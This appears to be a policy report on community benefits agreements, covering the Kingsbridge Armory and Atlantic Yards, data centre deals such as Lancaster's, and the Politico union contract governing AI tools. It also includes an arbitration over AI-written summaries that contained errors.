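### The case for private agreements at Kingsbridge Armory

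In *Do Community Benefits Agreements Benefit Communities?*, De Barbieri (2016) argues that a CBA should be a private contract with an inclusive coalition, because government involvement gives the developer constitutional protections. The article's main example is the Kingsbridge Armory, a huge military hall in the Bronx that the city took over in the 1990s and left mostly empty.

A local organising group, the Northwest Bronx Community and Clergy Coalition, built an alliance to make sure any redevelopment benefited the neighbourhood. When the city chose a company to turn the armory into a shopping mall, the alliance asked for a living wage and the company refused. The alliance then lobbied the city council, which rejected the mall by 45 votes to 1. The next developer, which wanted to build an ice sports centre, approached the alliance on its own initiative and agreed to living wages from the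 start.

The resulting agreement, which 25 organisations signed in 2013, was to last 99 years. De Barbieri's shorter 2017 article of the same title lists the terms, including $8 million towards a community space of about 52,000 square feet, $1 million a year in free or discounted use of the ice, and at least 1% of rink rental revenue. A worker whose employer paid less than the living wage could sue the developer and recover legal fees, even without having signed the agreement.

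Kingsbridge is good evidence that a private coalition can win definite terms, but weaker evidence that it can do so without the government, because the alliance's leverage came from being able to influence a public vote. The alliance also needed 17 years of organising and hundreds of hours of lawyers' time, much of it donated. De Barbieri was one of the alliance's lawyers, so the account comes from inside the negotiations.

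The ice centre was never built. According to Norwood News, the agreement was to take effect only once the building was complete. A state court later ruled that the developer had missed a 2016 deadline to show it had the financing, and City Limits, a New York news site, found the armory still empty. The alliance could not use its right to sue because the developer's duties never began.

In October 2025 the city council approved another plan for the armory, with a CBA it values at $130 million (New York City Council, 2025). More than 30 local organisations are involved, and 1% of gross revenue is to go to community ownership and wealth-building. The Northwest Bronx coalition is now also one of the plan's proposers, which may give it more influence over the project but also makes it harder for the coalition to oppose the developer.

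### Eight signatories in Brooklyn

Atlantic Yards, a plan for a basketball arena surrounded by housing and offices, shows how badly private representation can fail. The developer, Forest City Ratner, signed a CBA in June 2005 with eight groups, which Rosado lists in *The Role of Community Benefits Agreements in Increasing Equity and Inclusion*. Two had a stake in jobs and contracts: the New York State Association of Minority Contractors and Brooklyn United for Innovative Local Development (BUILD). Three were concerned with housing: Public Housing Communities, the First Atlantic Terminal Housing Committee and the Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now (ACORN). The other three were the Downtown Brooklyn Neighborhood Alliance, the All-Faith Council of Brooklyn and the Downtown Brooklyn Educational Consortium.

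The developer had proposed the agreement and convened the talks. More than 50 groups opposed the project. Groups opposed to the arena took no part in the talks, though accounts differ on whether the developer excluded them or they refused to come. According to press reports that Been cites, only two of the eight signatories had incorporated before negotiations began, and BUILD incorporated days before announcing its support.

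Several signatories also took the developer's money. Atlantic Yards Report (2006), a blog critical of the project, traced at least $538,000: $350,000 to the Educational Consortium, $138,000 to BUILD and $50,000 to the Neighborhood Alliance. BUILD also received office space, computers and furniture. The developer's spokesman said the company had given money to some of the groups, "maybe all", so the total was probably higher. Atlantic Yards Report (2016) recounts that ACORN's New York leader, Bertha Lewis, signed a document requiring her to support the project publicly and later raised money from the developer for the national organisation. Groups that negotiated the early Los Angeles agreements refused all money from developers.

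It is less clear whom the eight represented. ACORN was an established national organisation, and the Educational Consortium brought together six groups already working with children and families in central Brooklyn. But according to court papers quoted by Atlantic Yards Report (2014), the developer's own consultant found that most of the signatories, including BUILD, had been set up for the agreement and had no history as organisations. The blog adds that some of their leaders had a record of local work. The terms followed the groups' own interests, with ACORN responsible for the housing programme, BUILD for job training and the Educational Consortium for planning new schools.

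Freddie Hamilton, who ran the consortium, defended taking the money. She said that none of the signatories had the power to stop the project, which the mayor and governor supported, and that someone had to stand up for very disadvantaged people when there was something to win. Her argument is a reasonable defense of accepting a grant, but a weaker one of calling the result a community agreement, because a group that cannot stop a project can still make it look as if local people consented.

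The groups' dependence became a problem when the contract needed enforcing, because only signatories could enforce it and the developer never hired the independent monitor it required. ACORN closed in 2010 and BUILD in 2012, and City Limits described most of the eight as defunct or dormant. Trainees from a BUILD programme sued both BUILD and the developer over unpaid wages and false promises, and a federal judge let their main claims go to trial, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Workers Scammed by Atlantic Yards Training Program* (2014). The state and the developer made new housing commitments in 2014, but in a settlement with different groups. Atlantic Yards Report's *Did the Community Benefits Agreement survive the Greenland deal?* (2017) reports that when the project gained a new majority owner, the 2005 agreement passed to the new joint venture in a document that still listed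 ACORN as a signatory.

### Inclusion, patronage and the missing mandate

Rosado (2015), in *What Will the Neighbors Say?*, compared projects in California, New York, Wisconsin and Florida. Rosado treats Atlantic Yards as political patronage, in which well-connected local leaders negotiate privately and capture the benefits for themselves. The opposite type is the inclusive agreement, modeled by L.A. Live, in which a broad coalition negotiates openly and officials treat it as a serious party. Rosado found that the relationship between civic groups and the officials representing the area best explained which type emerged. Both types appear in both California and New York. In the Bronx, Rosado classes Kingsbridge as inclusive and Yankee Stadium as patronage.

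The size of the benefits, however, depended mainly on the local property market. An inclusive coalition in a weak market may win less than a handful of insiders in a booming one. The coalition's breadth seems to matter more for who gets the benefits and whether anyone independent is left to enforce the agreement.

Been's objection applies even to inclusive coalitions. Under New York's normal procedure, elected officials or their appointees decide on a project after public hearings, and voters can remove the elected officials. A coalition is unelected and can sign an agreement without giving notice or holding a hearing. Its agreement can also commit other people's resources. The affordable housing in the Atlantic Yards agreement relied on public subsidies that the city might have spent in poorer neighbourhoods, and officials who refused the subsidies would have risked being blamed for breaking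 the promise.

De Barbieri replies that groups formed specifically to sign an agreement do not represent the community, and that nobody should call their deals community benefits agreements. But someone still has to decide which coalitions are genuine, and if a government decides, it can pack the talks with its allies.

A better reply is that representation through elected government is often weak. New York's neighbourhood boards only advise, and the borough president can replace their members. At Atlantic Yards, the city and state agreed to use a state agency's power to override the city's review, so the city council never had a vote on the project and residents could not influence it through their council members.

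A coalition binds only its own members. The Brooklyn groups that had not signed were free to keep fighting the project, and lawsuits went on for years. An unrepresentative deal does mostly political damage, because officials can cite it as proof of local support. Officials could limit this damage if, before giving a deal any weight, they checked who signed it, who paid the signers and who objected. Similar safeguards have been proposed, including publishing the terms before the last public hearing.

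Elections could give community negotiators the mandate they lack. The World Resources Institute suggests an independently elected community board that negotiates alongside the local government and the developer. Detroit already has neighbourhood councils for large projects, though the public elects only some of their members. An elected board would answer much of Been's objection, but low turnout could still let a few organised groups control it.

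### Confidentiality agreements

Voters can hold a public signatory accountable only if they know what it is negotiating. The World Resources Institute reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with data centres have signed non-disclosure agreements. These can cover the whole package on offer, and residents may get only a few weeks' notice before a vote. In Lancaster, the local group Lancaster Stands Up complained that officials had shut the public out of the talks and hidden the details of the agreement until the last minute.

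The Federation of American Scientists points out that contracts give the public less opportunity to comment than ordinances do. A confidentiality agreement makes this worse, because residents cannot tell officials what to ask for if they do not know how much water the project would use or which company is behind it. Officials also bargain with less information, because they cannot find out what the same company offered other towns.

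Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company is buying, and designs may contain trade secrets. The institute accepts narrow, temporary protection for such information but wants figures on water, energy and infrastructure to be public, even in private CBAs. Big Rapids Township in Michigan has barred its officials and staff from signing blanket confidentiality agreements. By 2026, legislators in ten states had introduced bills to stop state and municipal employees from signing them. Unlike a local rule, a statewide one cannot be avoided by moving the project to a more secretive town nearby.

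Private coalitions have no general duty to publish anything. New York residents could not easily obtain some of the city's early CBAs, even though the coalitions had signed them in the community's name.

### Who could sign for people affected by an AI system

A neighbourhood has boundaries, but the people an AI system assesses, monitors or replaces may have nothing else in common, and there is no established practice for deciding who should sign for them. An organisation that signs on their behalf needs a membership that includes them, a mandate from them, and the legal capacity to make and enforce a contract.

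| Candidate | Membership | Mandate | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Current employees it represents | Majority support | Can bargain and sue |
| Tribal government | Enrolled citizens | Usually elections | Can contract and sue as a government |
| Tenants' association | Current tenants | Often elections | Can usually contract if incorporated |
| Patient organisation | Usually a small share of patients | Rarely elections | Can usually contract |
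| Claimants' group or legal aid office | Usually a small share of claimants | Members or clients only | Can contract, or sue for clients |
| Class representative in a lawsuit | Everyone in the court's definition | A judge's approval | Can settle the claims in that lawsuit |

Unions are the best representatives for current workers. American law also forbids an employer to finance or dominate a union, a protection that Brooklyn residents did not have against Forest City Ratner. But a union does not represent customers or the applicants a hiring model rejects.

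A tribal government has an even stronger claim to speak for its people, and it may control land or services that the deployer needs. A company would probably ask the tribe to waive its immunity from lawsuits so that both sides could enforce the deal. The tribe has less authority over systems that a state or private firm uses on tribal citizens who live outside its territory.

Tenants can organise because they share a landlord. Federal rules require public housing authorities to recognise properly elected resident councils. In Brooklyn in 2019, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a private rent-regulated complex, fought a plan to install facial recognition at the entrances. The landlord, which needed permission from the state housing agency, dropped the plan after the tenants objected. Applicants whom screening software rejects have no tenant association because they never become tenants.

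The obvious groups to represent patients often lack independence. Many patient charities take money from the health industry, and hospitals commonly choose the members of their own patient advisory councils. Federally funded community health centres are more promising because patients must generally make up a majority of the governing board. Such a board could refuse to buy an AI system, although the other patients need not have elected its members.

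Benefit claimants are the hardest of these groups to organise. The agency knows who they are but cannot simply give their names to a campaign group. A class action avoids this problem because the court defines the group and must approve any settlement as fair to its members. In Idaho, disabled people sued over a formula that set their Medicaid care budgets, and the state agreed in a class settlement to replace it. But most of the claimants had no part in choosing who represented them.

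A contract depends less on any one signatory if it gives affected people their own right to enforce it, as the Kingsbridge wage clause did. For example, a legal aid office could negotiate an agency's promise to have a human review every benefit refusal, with a right for any claimant to sue if the agency breaks it. Claimants could then enforce the promise even if the office closed or came to depend on the agency's money. They would need to know about the promise, so the agency would have to print it on each refusal letter.

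Someone still has to negotiate the promise under this arrangement. Rejected job applicants and people who walk past a camera have no membership body, so a city or state is the most realistic signatory. It would have a mandate from its own voters, but not from applicants who live elsewhere.

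## Negotiating the terms of a data centre agreement

A local government that signs an agreement for a data centre usually gives up tax revenue or some of its freedom to change the rules. In return it gets money, and limits on how the developer builds and runs the site.

### What ten agreements contain

The ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared come from eight states. It obtained all but Lancaster's through public records requests. Because the titles vary, a resident of DeKalb, Illinois, would have had to ask for an "annexation and development agreement", and a resident of Festus, Missouri, for an "infrastructure development and funding agreement". The federation sorted the terms into 15 subjects:

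| Agreements that mention it | Subject |
|---|---|
| 10 | Compliance with the law |
| 9 | Taxes; transparency; remedies; transfer to new owners |
| 8 | Public improvements; financial contributions |
| 7 | Employment |
| 6 | Energy; water; mortgages and foreclosure |
| 5 | Noise |
| 3 | Lighting; compulsory purchase of land |
| 2 | Electronic waste |

None of the subjects concerns what anyone uses the computers for. The opening paragraphs of Lancaster's agreement mention that the buildings will house servers for AI applications and that the first tenant is CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. But the clauses that follow don't limit what CoreWeave or its customers may run.

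The counts show only how many agreements mention a subject, and some mentions require very little. The Marysville, Ohio, agreement counts under public improvements because the developer and the city agree to cooperate on road and traffic issues in a commercially reasonable way. The DeKalb agreement counts under energy, although it makes clean energy optional.

Some agreements penalise developers financially for missing job targets, contrary to the federation's summary, which concludes that none has binding employment terms. The federation's own entries show that El Paso can cut the developer's tax grants if the data centre has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer owes extra payments if it does not create 70 jobs with an average wage of at least $100,000. Frederick County, Maryland, later rejected its agreement, and the St. Louis terms were not final, although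 the federation describes all ten agreements as executed.

### Lancaster's agreement, clause by clause

Lancaster's agreement covers three data centres on an east and a west campus, with about 2 million square feet of floor space. The developer is Chirisa Technology Parks, and the companies that own the land are the other parties to the contract. The city bargained from a weak position because its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that existing rules already allowed data centres on both sites, and the owners had bought the land and started work on that basis. WITF (2025) reported that a resident appealed, arguing that the officer had wrongly classified data centres as "wholesale trade and storage". The city could still offer an exemption from new data centre zoning rules that its staff were drafting.

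The City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), a draft from the month of the council's vote, commits the owners to pay $20 million. Half goes to a local foundation for economic development and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. Columbia Law School put the total at $20.25 million because it added a $250,000 payment for planning, but the agreement counts that payment toward the first instalment.

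All $20 million depends on the two buildings on the east campus. For each one, $5 million falls due when its construction financing begins and another $5 million when it starts operating. The west campus building, which will be the largest of the three, adds nothing to the total. If the developer never builds the second east building, $10 million will never fall due.

A committee of six decides by majority vote how to spend the foundation's half. Two members represent the owners and, as Columbia Law School observed, none directly represents the community. The payments are unusually secure because the owners must provide either a $20 million letter of credit, which is a bank's commitment to pay the city on request, or a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million.

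The water clause is the most specific environmental term. Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day, about what 65 American households use, according to Columbia Law School. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The cap applies only to municipal water, so it would not cover a private well.

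The clean energy clause is much weaker than it first appears. All electricity for the data centres must be "derived from clean energy sources", but the owners can satisfy this by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States. Each certificate records that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and its buyer can claim that electricity while running on whatever the local grid supplies. An owner who shows proof of a ten-year contract before a building opens also meets the requirement for the agreement's full 20 years, and so has no obligation to keep buying clean electricity in the second decade.

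Owners can make a payment in exchange for using less clean electricity. With a ten-year contract for 80% clean electricity, the payment is $2.5 million on the east campus and $5 million on the west. At 60%, the payments double. Suppose an east campus building uses 100 megawatts around the clock, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At 80%, the remaining 20% is about 1.75 million megawatt-hours over ten years, so a $2.5 million payment is about $1.43 per megawatt-hour. If certificates cost more than that, an owner would rather make the payment than buy them. Columbia Law School pointed out that the agreement does not state how much electricity the buildings will use, so residents cannot do this calculation with the real figure.

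A separate $10 million letter of credit secures these payments. It shrinks by $2.5 million each time a building opens with a contract for 100% clean electricity, but it cannot fall below $5 million until all three buildings have reached at least the 60% level. The letter would not cover the full amount owed if both campuses settled for 60%. They would then owe at least $15 million, and the city's only remedy for a missed payment is to draw on the letter.

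Columbia Law School and the federation both criticise the noise clause for having no decibel limit. This is only partly fair, because the clause yields a figure in decibels once engineers have measured the noise before construction. Each campus must not raise noise at the nearest homes and parks above the level in the quietest hour measured, with separate limits for day and night. In a quiet neighbourhood, that could be stricter than an ordinary fixed limit. The clause also covers industrial noise, such as the data centre's fans and backup generators, which the city's noise ordinance does not, as Reber reported in *Data center noise won't be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances*.

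The larger problem is the limits on testing. The owners must test for noise when they finish the buildings. After that, the city can require a check only if it receives a complaint it finds reasonable, and only once every two years. A neighbour who complains a month after one of these checks may have to wait another 23 months for the next.

The federation puts the expected number of employees at 150, while Columbia Law School puts it at 300. The agreement gives a figure of about 150 for each of the two campuses, or 300 in total, but this is only an expectation in the background section and is not binding. On local hiring, the owners promise "good faith efforts" and a plan with percentage goals that they will set later. Their promise about emergencies is firmer, since they must pay any amount above $25,000 that a callout costs the city.

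If an owner breaks a non-monetary promise, the city must give it 30 days to fix the breach, or 60 if the work takes longer. The city can then ask a court to order compliance. Both sides have already agreed that money would be an inadequate remedy, which should make such an order easier to get. The city describes an order to stop operating as its strongest remedy. Residents have no remedies because only the parties can enforce the agreement. The owners' liability is generally limited to their stake in the property. The World Resources Institute warns that a company created for a single project may go bankrupt or dissolve, and recommends that its parent company sign too.

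In exchange, the city exempted the east campus from the coming zoning rules. It also exempted the west campus, provided the owner submits development plans within two years. The second exemption may have been more valuable, since the owner had not yet filed plans for the site and Chirisa had said it had no timeline for developing it. The city therefore gave up its best chance to regulate the largest building. In return, it got limits on noise and water there but no share of the $20 million.

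Residents had little time to consider any of this. The council scheduled its vote for 20 November 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025), and the group Lancaster Stands Up said it received a version of the text only two days earlier. Business groups had more contact with the developer. In a letter of support written the day before the vote, the Lancaster Chamber (2025) and three other organisations described several weeks of direct engagement with Chirisa. One of the four, the economic development company EDC Lancaster County, has a seat on the committee that spends the foundation's money.

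### Firm and soft promises elsewhere

The ten agreements often deal with the same subject in very different ways:

| Subject | Firmer wording | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Lancaster: $20 million, backed by a letter of credit | Pima County, Arizona: projected sums, paid at the developer's discretion |
| Noise | Frederick County: 55 decibels at the boundary (never in force) | DeKalb: walls and fences, with no limit or testing |
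| Water | Lancaster: 20,000 gallons a day per campus | Festus: a plan for the parties to agree later |
| Jobs | Warrenton: 70 jobs, or extra payments | Marysville: about 50 jobs, as a good-faith estimate |
| Closure | Marysville: repayment of up to three years of tax relief | Lancaster: talks about ending the agreement early |

Frederick County's noise limit is precise enough that anyone with a suitable meter could stand at the boundary and check whether the noise exceeded 55 decibels. The limit was also a concession, since the industrial zoning allowed 70. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, noise at 70 decibels carries about 32 times as much sound energy as noise at 55. The Festus agreement, by contrast, only repeats the 60-decibel limit in the city code. On O'Faircheallaigh's scale for mining agreements, a promise to obey existing environmental law scores one point out of six.

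St. Louis has the most carefully specified penalty. The city expects a data centre in its Armory district to generate $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years, including more than $206 million for public schools. From 2029, it will compare each year's revenue with the projection for that year. If revenue falls short, the developer must pay $15,000 for every $100,000 of the shortfall. These payments are liquidated damages, which a contract fixes in advance for a stated breach.

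Suppose the data centre is projected to generate $45 million in tax in one year but generates $35 million. The developer owes $15,000 for each $100,000 of the $10 million shortfall, or $1.5 million, which leaves the city and its schools $8.5 million short. Even if the data centre generated no tax over the decade, the developer would owe only about $65 million. But the city would not have to prove that the developer did anything wrong, and it could use its own tax records to show the shortfall.

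The St. Louis terms on renewable energy are much looser. The developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half of its electricity from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it must "endeavor" to buy renewable energy credits. To show a breach, the city would have to prove that the developer made too little effort both to meet the target and to buy the credits.

The Pima County agreement sets precise payments, but the developer can decide whether to make them. The county also gave up most of its remedies. It cannot seek specific performance, the court order that Lancaster relies on, or several kinds of damages, including compensation for indirect losses. If the developer breaks its promise on renewable energy, the county cannot go to court. The two sides must meet and, if that fails, enter non-binding mediation. The county did get a requirement for air cooling, which uses far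 less water than many other systems and is particularly useful in a desert.

Few of the terms deal directly with the people who live closest to the site. The most notable exception is Festus's voluntary buyout programme for certain homes within 1,000 feet of the project. It gives the owners a decision of their own, but only about whether to sell and leave. They can sell at any time from the first project permit until three years after the data centre gets its occupancy permit.

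### The price in taxes

A developer's payments to a community can be much smaller than the tax relief it receives. The data centre company QTS will pay $18 million into a community betterment fund in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, over the life of its project. The city will rebate 70% of the project's property taxes for 20 years, subject to some limits, at an estimated cost of $529 million, or about 29 times what QTS will pay into the fund.

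That comparison leaves out the tax the company still pays. The federation reports expected property taxes of up to $1 billion, so about $471 million would remain after the rebate. The fund's $18 million would bring local government's total to about $489 million. If QTS would have built in Cedar Rapids without the rebate, local government has given up more than half a billion dollars in exchange for $18 million. If QTS would otherwise have gone elsewhere, local government has gained about $489 million, before counting the expense of serving the data centre and the burden of living with it.

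Officials cannot know which is true, but they can calculate how confident they need to be. Without a rebate, the expected revenue is $1 billion multiplied by the chance that the company builds anyway, which equals $489 million when that chance is about 49%. On these figures, the rebate makes sense only if officials think the company is more likely than not to go elsewhere without it. The company has an incentive to encourage that belief, and officials negotiating under a confidentiality agreement have few ways to test it.

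The fund does give Cedar Rapids some control. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* notes that city officials decide how to spend it and that the companies have input but no veto. Google has a similar agreement with the city and contributes roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a year for each building.

El Paso's deal with Meta also ties tax relief to jobs, but the job requirement is modest. For the first phase, the city and county offer incentives worth about $110 million if Meta invests $800 million and keeps 50 jobs. That is about $2.2 million for each required job. According to Brookings, Meta told the city it planned to employ 100 people at the facility, so it could employ half that number and still meet the job requirement. The incentives could total $550 million over all phases.

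Sometimes the community payments are conditional on tax relief. Festus is due to receive $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, but only if the developer gets a tax abatement on its equipment. The abatement covers all of the tax for five years, 95% for the next ten and 75% for another ten. The city is in effect getting back part of the tax it agreed not to collect.

Warrenton, a city of 8,429 residents, will issue $85 billion in bonds, or about $10 million per resident. Under the arrangement, the city takes ownership of the computer equipment and leases it back to the developer, which makes the equipment exempt from property tax. The debt is probably less alarming than its size suggests, because in deals of this type the company usually buys the bonds itself, and the city repays them only from the company's rent. The cost to residents is the lost tax, since the developer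 will pay most local bodies only a quarter of what it would otherwise owe.

A data centre agreement does not have to include a tax abatement. Lancaster gave no city tax breaks, and the St. Louis developer agreed not to seek any. The federation recommends that governments offer incentives only if they can reopen negotiations after five years, because data centres may rise sharply in value while needing fewer staff. One local official it interviewed thought incentives were necessary, but advised others to understand their tax structure before talks began. The official warned that a government that gives too much away loses its main reason for wanting a data centre.

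### Promising not to change the rules

A developer about to spend billions of dollars wants assurance that the next council will not change the zoning, and some agreements provide it by freezing the rules that apply to the project. In DeKalb, ordinances passed after the project's approval apply to the developers only if they choose to accept them. If the city later finds that its noise or generator rules are too loose, it cannot tighten them for the data centre without the developers' consent.

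A freeze on new local rules costs a government nothing on the day it signs, so officials can easily undervalue it. It matters most for governments that are still learning about data centres, as many are. Local officials told the federation that a benefits agreement should supplement an ordinance and cannot replace one. A freeze makes that advice hard to follow unless the government writes its ordinance before signing.

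Frederick County came close to a much larger trade of this kind. On 1 September 2026 the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, announced what she called a community benefit agreement with Catellus, the master developer of a data centre campus in Adamstown. It was still an application from Catellus, and Frederick County (2026) opened it for public comment until 10 September. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) lists the offer as including $30 million for an elementary school, $40 million for a community centre and recreational space, $14.5 million for workforce training, and a 433-acre nature reserve. Catellus would also build nearly 20% less data centre space and cut its use of drinking water by 80%. According to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026), the water cut would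 begin only when a new reclaimed water system came into service.

In return, the county would have locked in its development rules for at least eight years and possibly 13, according to the radio station WCBM (2026). Any county action that reduced the permitted density, restricted the use of the land or otherwise weakened the developer's ability to build would automatically have been a breach. Catellus could then have sought damages after 60 days, and its own deadlines would have stopped running. The county would have been free to move money between the listed projects, and Catellus would have had to publicly support a future state tax on data centre equipment. That last term is rare, since communities usually promise political support to developers in exchange for benefits.

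Fitzwater rejected the application on 14 September, four days after the comment period ended. She also extended the county's pause on data centre applications until 1 July 2027, as Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) reported. The timing suggests that residents' objections had some effect, even though a court had already denied them a referendum.

By refusing the agreement, the county gave up $110 million, a cut in water use and a 55-decibel limit. It had approved data centre development there before the talks began, and if Catellus eventually builds under the old zoning, its neighbours may have to live with 70 decibels. But the county can now use the pause to write stricter rules, which the agreement would have prevented it from applying to this project.

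Leaving an agreement after signing it is harder. In June 2026 the city council of Coachella, California, voted to terminate its development agreement with Stronghold Power Systems, which wanted to build six data centres. It also imposed a 45-day moratorium and asked staff to draft a permanent ban (KVCR News, 2026). Residents had packed the council chamber to demand this. They could still influence their council, but city officials acknowledged that ending the signed agreement would probably lead to a lawsuit at taxpayers' expense (PS Tribune, 2026).

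### Whether to sign at all

Supporters of these agreements argue that many data centres will go ahead anyway, and that a contract can give communities protections that the law does not. The World Resources Institute makes this argument mainly for places with weak rules, where an agreement may be the community's main defence. It considers Lancaster's water, energy and noise terms a good model. It accepts that some communities would not welcome a large data centre under any agreement, and it advises governments to put basic protections into zoning and nuisance law first.

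Brookings is more concerned with keeping construction going. Its report warns that local opposition could slow the building of data centres and the growth of AI, and presents agreements as a way to address residents' concerns. It recommends legally binding contracts with public dashboards, realistic tax projections and exit fees if a data centre closes early, and cites a proposal for fines of up to $50,000 a day for wilful violations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which discloses this and states that donations do not influence its findings. The recommendations would still cost those companies money, but the report does not develop the option of refusing a project.

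Greg LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies and co-published the first manual on community benefits agreements. In Tech Policy Press, he argued that developers could use the agreements to whitewash bad deals. He doubts that any local benefits could offset the costs of the largest data centres. By his account, states lose 52 to 91 cents of every dollar in tax breaks they give to data centres, and Georgia alone is losing $2.5 billion this year. LeRoy wants states to repeal those tax breaks, make data centres pay for the new power capacity they need, and require 90 days' notice and three public hearings. He thinks communities should start to discuss benefits only after these conditions are met.

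Better drafting cannot make a town's agreement cover everyone who may pay for a data centre. LeRoy cites a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that customers across a 13-state electricity market paid $4.2 billion more in 2024 for power plants and transmission lines that data centres needed. Brookings cites contrary research, including a consultancy's finding that data centres generate enough revenue to cover their costs. If the $4.2 billion estimate is even roughly right, most of the people paying do not live in a host town. A town can negotiate a new fire station for itself, but it has no reason or authority to bargain for electricity customers two states away.

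LeRoy's order of reform is sensible for a state legislature. It is less helpful to a city like Lancaster, where the zoning already allowed the project and a state law might have come too late. Such a city does better with a water cap than without one. The objection is stronger where officials still have a free choice, as in Cedar Rapids, because there the agreement may help justify a tax break they did not have to give. In McLean County, Illinois, some people saw the agreements as a way to build trust and others saw them as empty promises (Howell, 2026, *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*).

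### Gifts instead of contracts

Many companies prefer to give host communities gifts without a formal agreement. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies donated $10 million for a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan. Meta paid $50,000 bonuses to teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Politicians have encouraged the practice, and the Maryland governor's energy office told counties to write "wish lists" for developers.

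Once paid, a gift has one advantage over a contract, because the giver can no longer back out. A teacher in Richland Parish with $50,000 in the bank is better off than a Lancaster resident waiting for a building that may never open. But the giver chooses the gift, and the recipients get no limits on noise or water use and no say in what happens next. If the gift is still only a promise, they may be unable to collect it. Daniel Metzger, of Columbia's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Spotlight PA (2026) that such informal contributions are not always legally enforceable.

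Broader corporate pledges have the same weakness. Brookings reports that one company has pledged not to ask communities for lower property tax rates. For a town like Cedar Rapids, that could be worth far more than a betterment fund. But the company can withdraw the pledge at any time unless a town secures the same commitment in a contract, as St. Louis has tried to do.

Conditional gifts can also be difficult to put into a binding agreement. NorthPoint Development proposed to pay $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a large data centre there for Amazon, and some residents called this a bribe. The offer would pay people near the site directly, which few of the formal agreements do. However, the households would be paid for a decision that local officials make, and anti-bribery laws make it difficult for officials to accept benefits explicitly in exchange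 for approval. Spotlight PA explains that officials can safely make binding agreements on benefits connected to the harm a project may do, such as limits on its water use or payments for the emergency services it relies on. A township could therefore write NorthPoint's noise and water limits into a contract more easily than its $10,000 payments.

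## Writing terms on system behaviour and rollout

None of the ten data centre agreements limits what anyone may do with the computers inside. Most contracts that limit the use of an AI system come from unions. One of the best documented covers the journalists at Politico, an American political news company.

### Sixty days' notice at Politico

Politico's journalists formed a union in 2021 and bargained for 20 months before reaching a first contract, according to *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract* by NewsGuild, the national journalists' union to which their local unit belongs. The contract, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild's *Agreement* (2024), runs from February 2024 to 31 January 2027.

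Its article on AI allows Politico to adopt the technology. The company must give the union 60 days' notice of new AI that will "materially and substantively" affect journalists' duties or may lead to layoffs. If the union asks, the company must bargain in good faith over the effects during those 60 days. If they reach no deal by then, the company can carry out its final proposal. A separate term requires AI that assists with newsgathering to meet Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". Journalists who lose their jobs to AI get ten extra weeks of severance pay and nine months on a preferential rehiring list.

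Politico launched two AI products without giving this notice. During the Democratic convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn, it published AI-written summaries on its homepage with no human editing. In March 2025 it released Report Builder, a tool developed with Capitol AI that wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) lists some of the errors. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. Report Builder's output described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law, and included invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist.

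The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. They must have concerned the convention summaries, since Report Builder came out seven months later. Under the contract, a grievance goes through two rounds of meetings with management and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final and binding. According to *AI in Court*, an article by Boston DSA, a socialist group sympathetic to the union, Politico argued that the journalists' contract didn't cover the tools because they came from the company's technology and business side.

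The arbitrator heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for the union on 26 November. He found that Politico had broken its duties on notice, bargaining and human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He accepted that AI was faster, but concluded that, as Politico had used it, AI was not yet as accurate or reliable as human work.

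Most public information about the ruling comes from the union, which had good reason to present it as a triumph, but the company did not contest the result. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces a message in which Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would honour their commitments. After months of further negotiation, Politico agreed to close Report Builder and never revive the summaries, as NewsGuild announced in May 2026 in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

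### How far the journalists' say extended

The Politico contract passes all five tests of an enforceable say, some more easily than others. The union had standing as the journalists' exclusive representative. The notice period was definite, although the company could argue over the words "materially and substantively". Detection was easy because the summaries appeared on the homepage of the journalists' own publication. An AI tool that helped managers decide whom to promote would have been much harder to notice. For a remedy, the union could take the breach to an arbitrator whose ruling bound the company, although the two sides then negotiated the closure of the tools. The terms covered rollout through the notice period and system behaviour through the oversight duty.

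The oversight duty probably did more than the notice period to close the tools. If Politico had notified the union in June 2024 and bargained until the convention, it could have launched the summaries over the union's objections under the notice clause, but it would still have needed people to oversee them. For Report Builder, that could have meant an editor checking every report before a subscriber received it, defeating much of the purpose of automation.

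However, the wording of the duty was risky for the union. The duty applies to AI that assists newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". A tool that writes finished reports for subscribers does not obviously assist newsgathering, and another arbitrator might have read the clause more narrowly. The ruling interprets one company's contract and does not bind arbitrators elsewhere, though NewsGuild calls it an important precedent.

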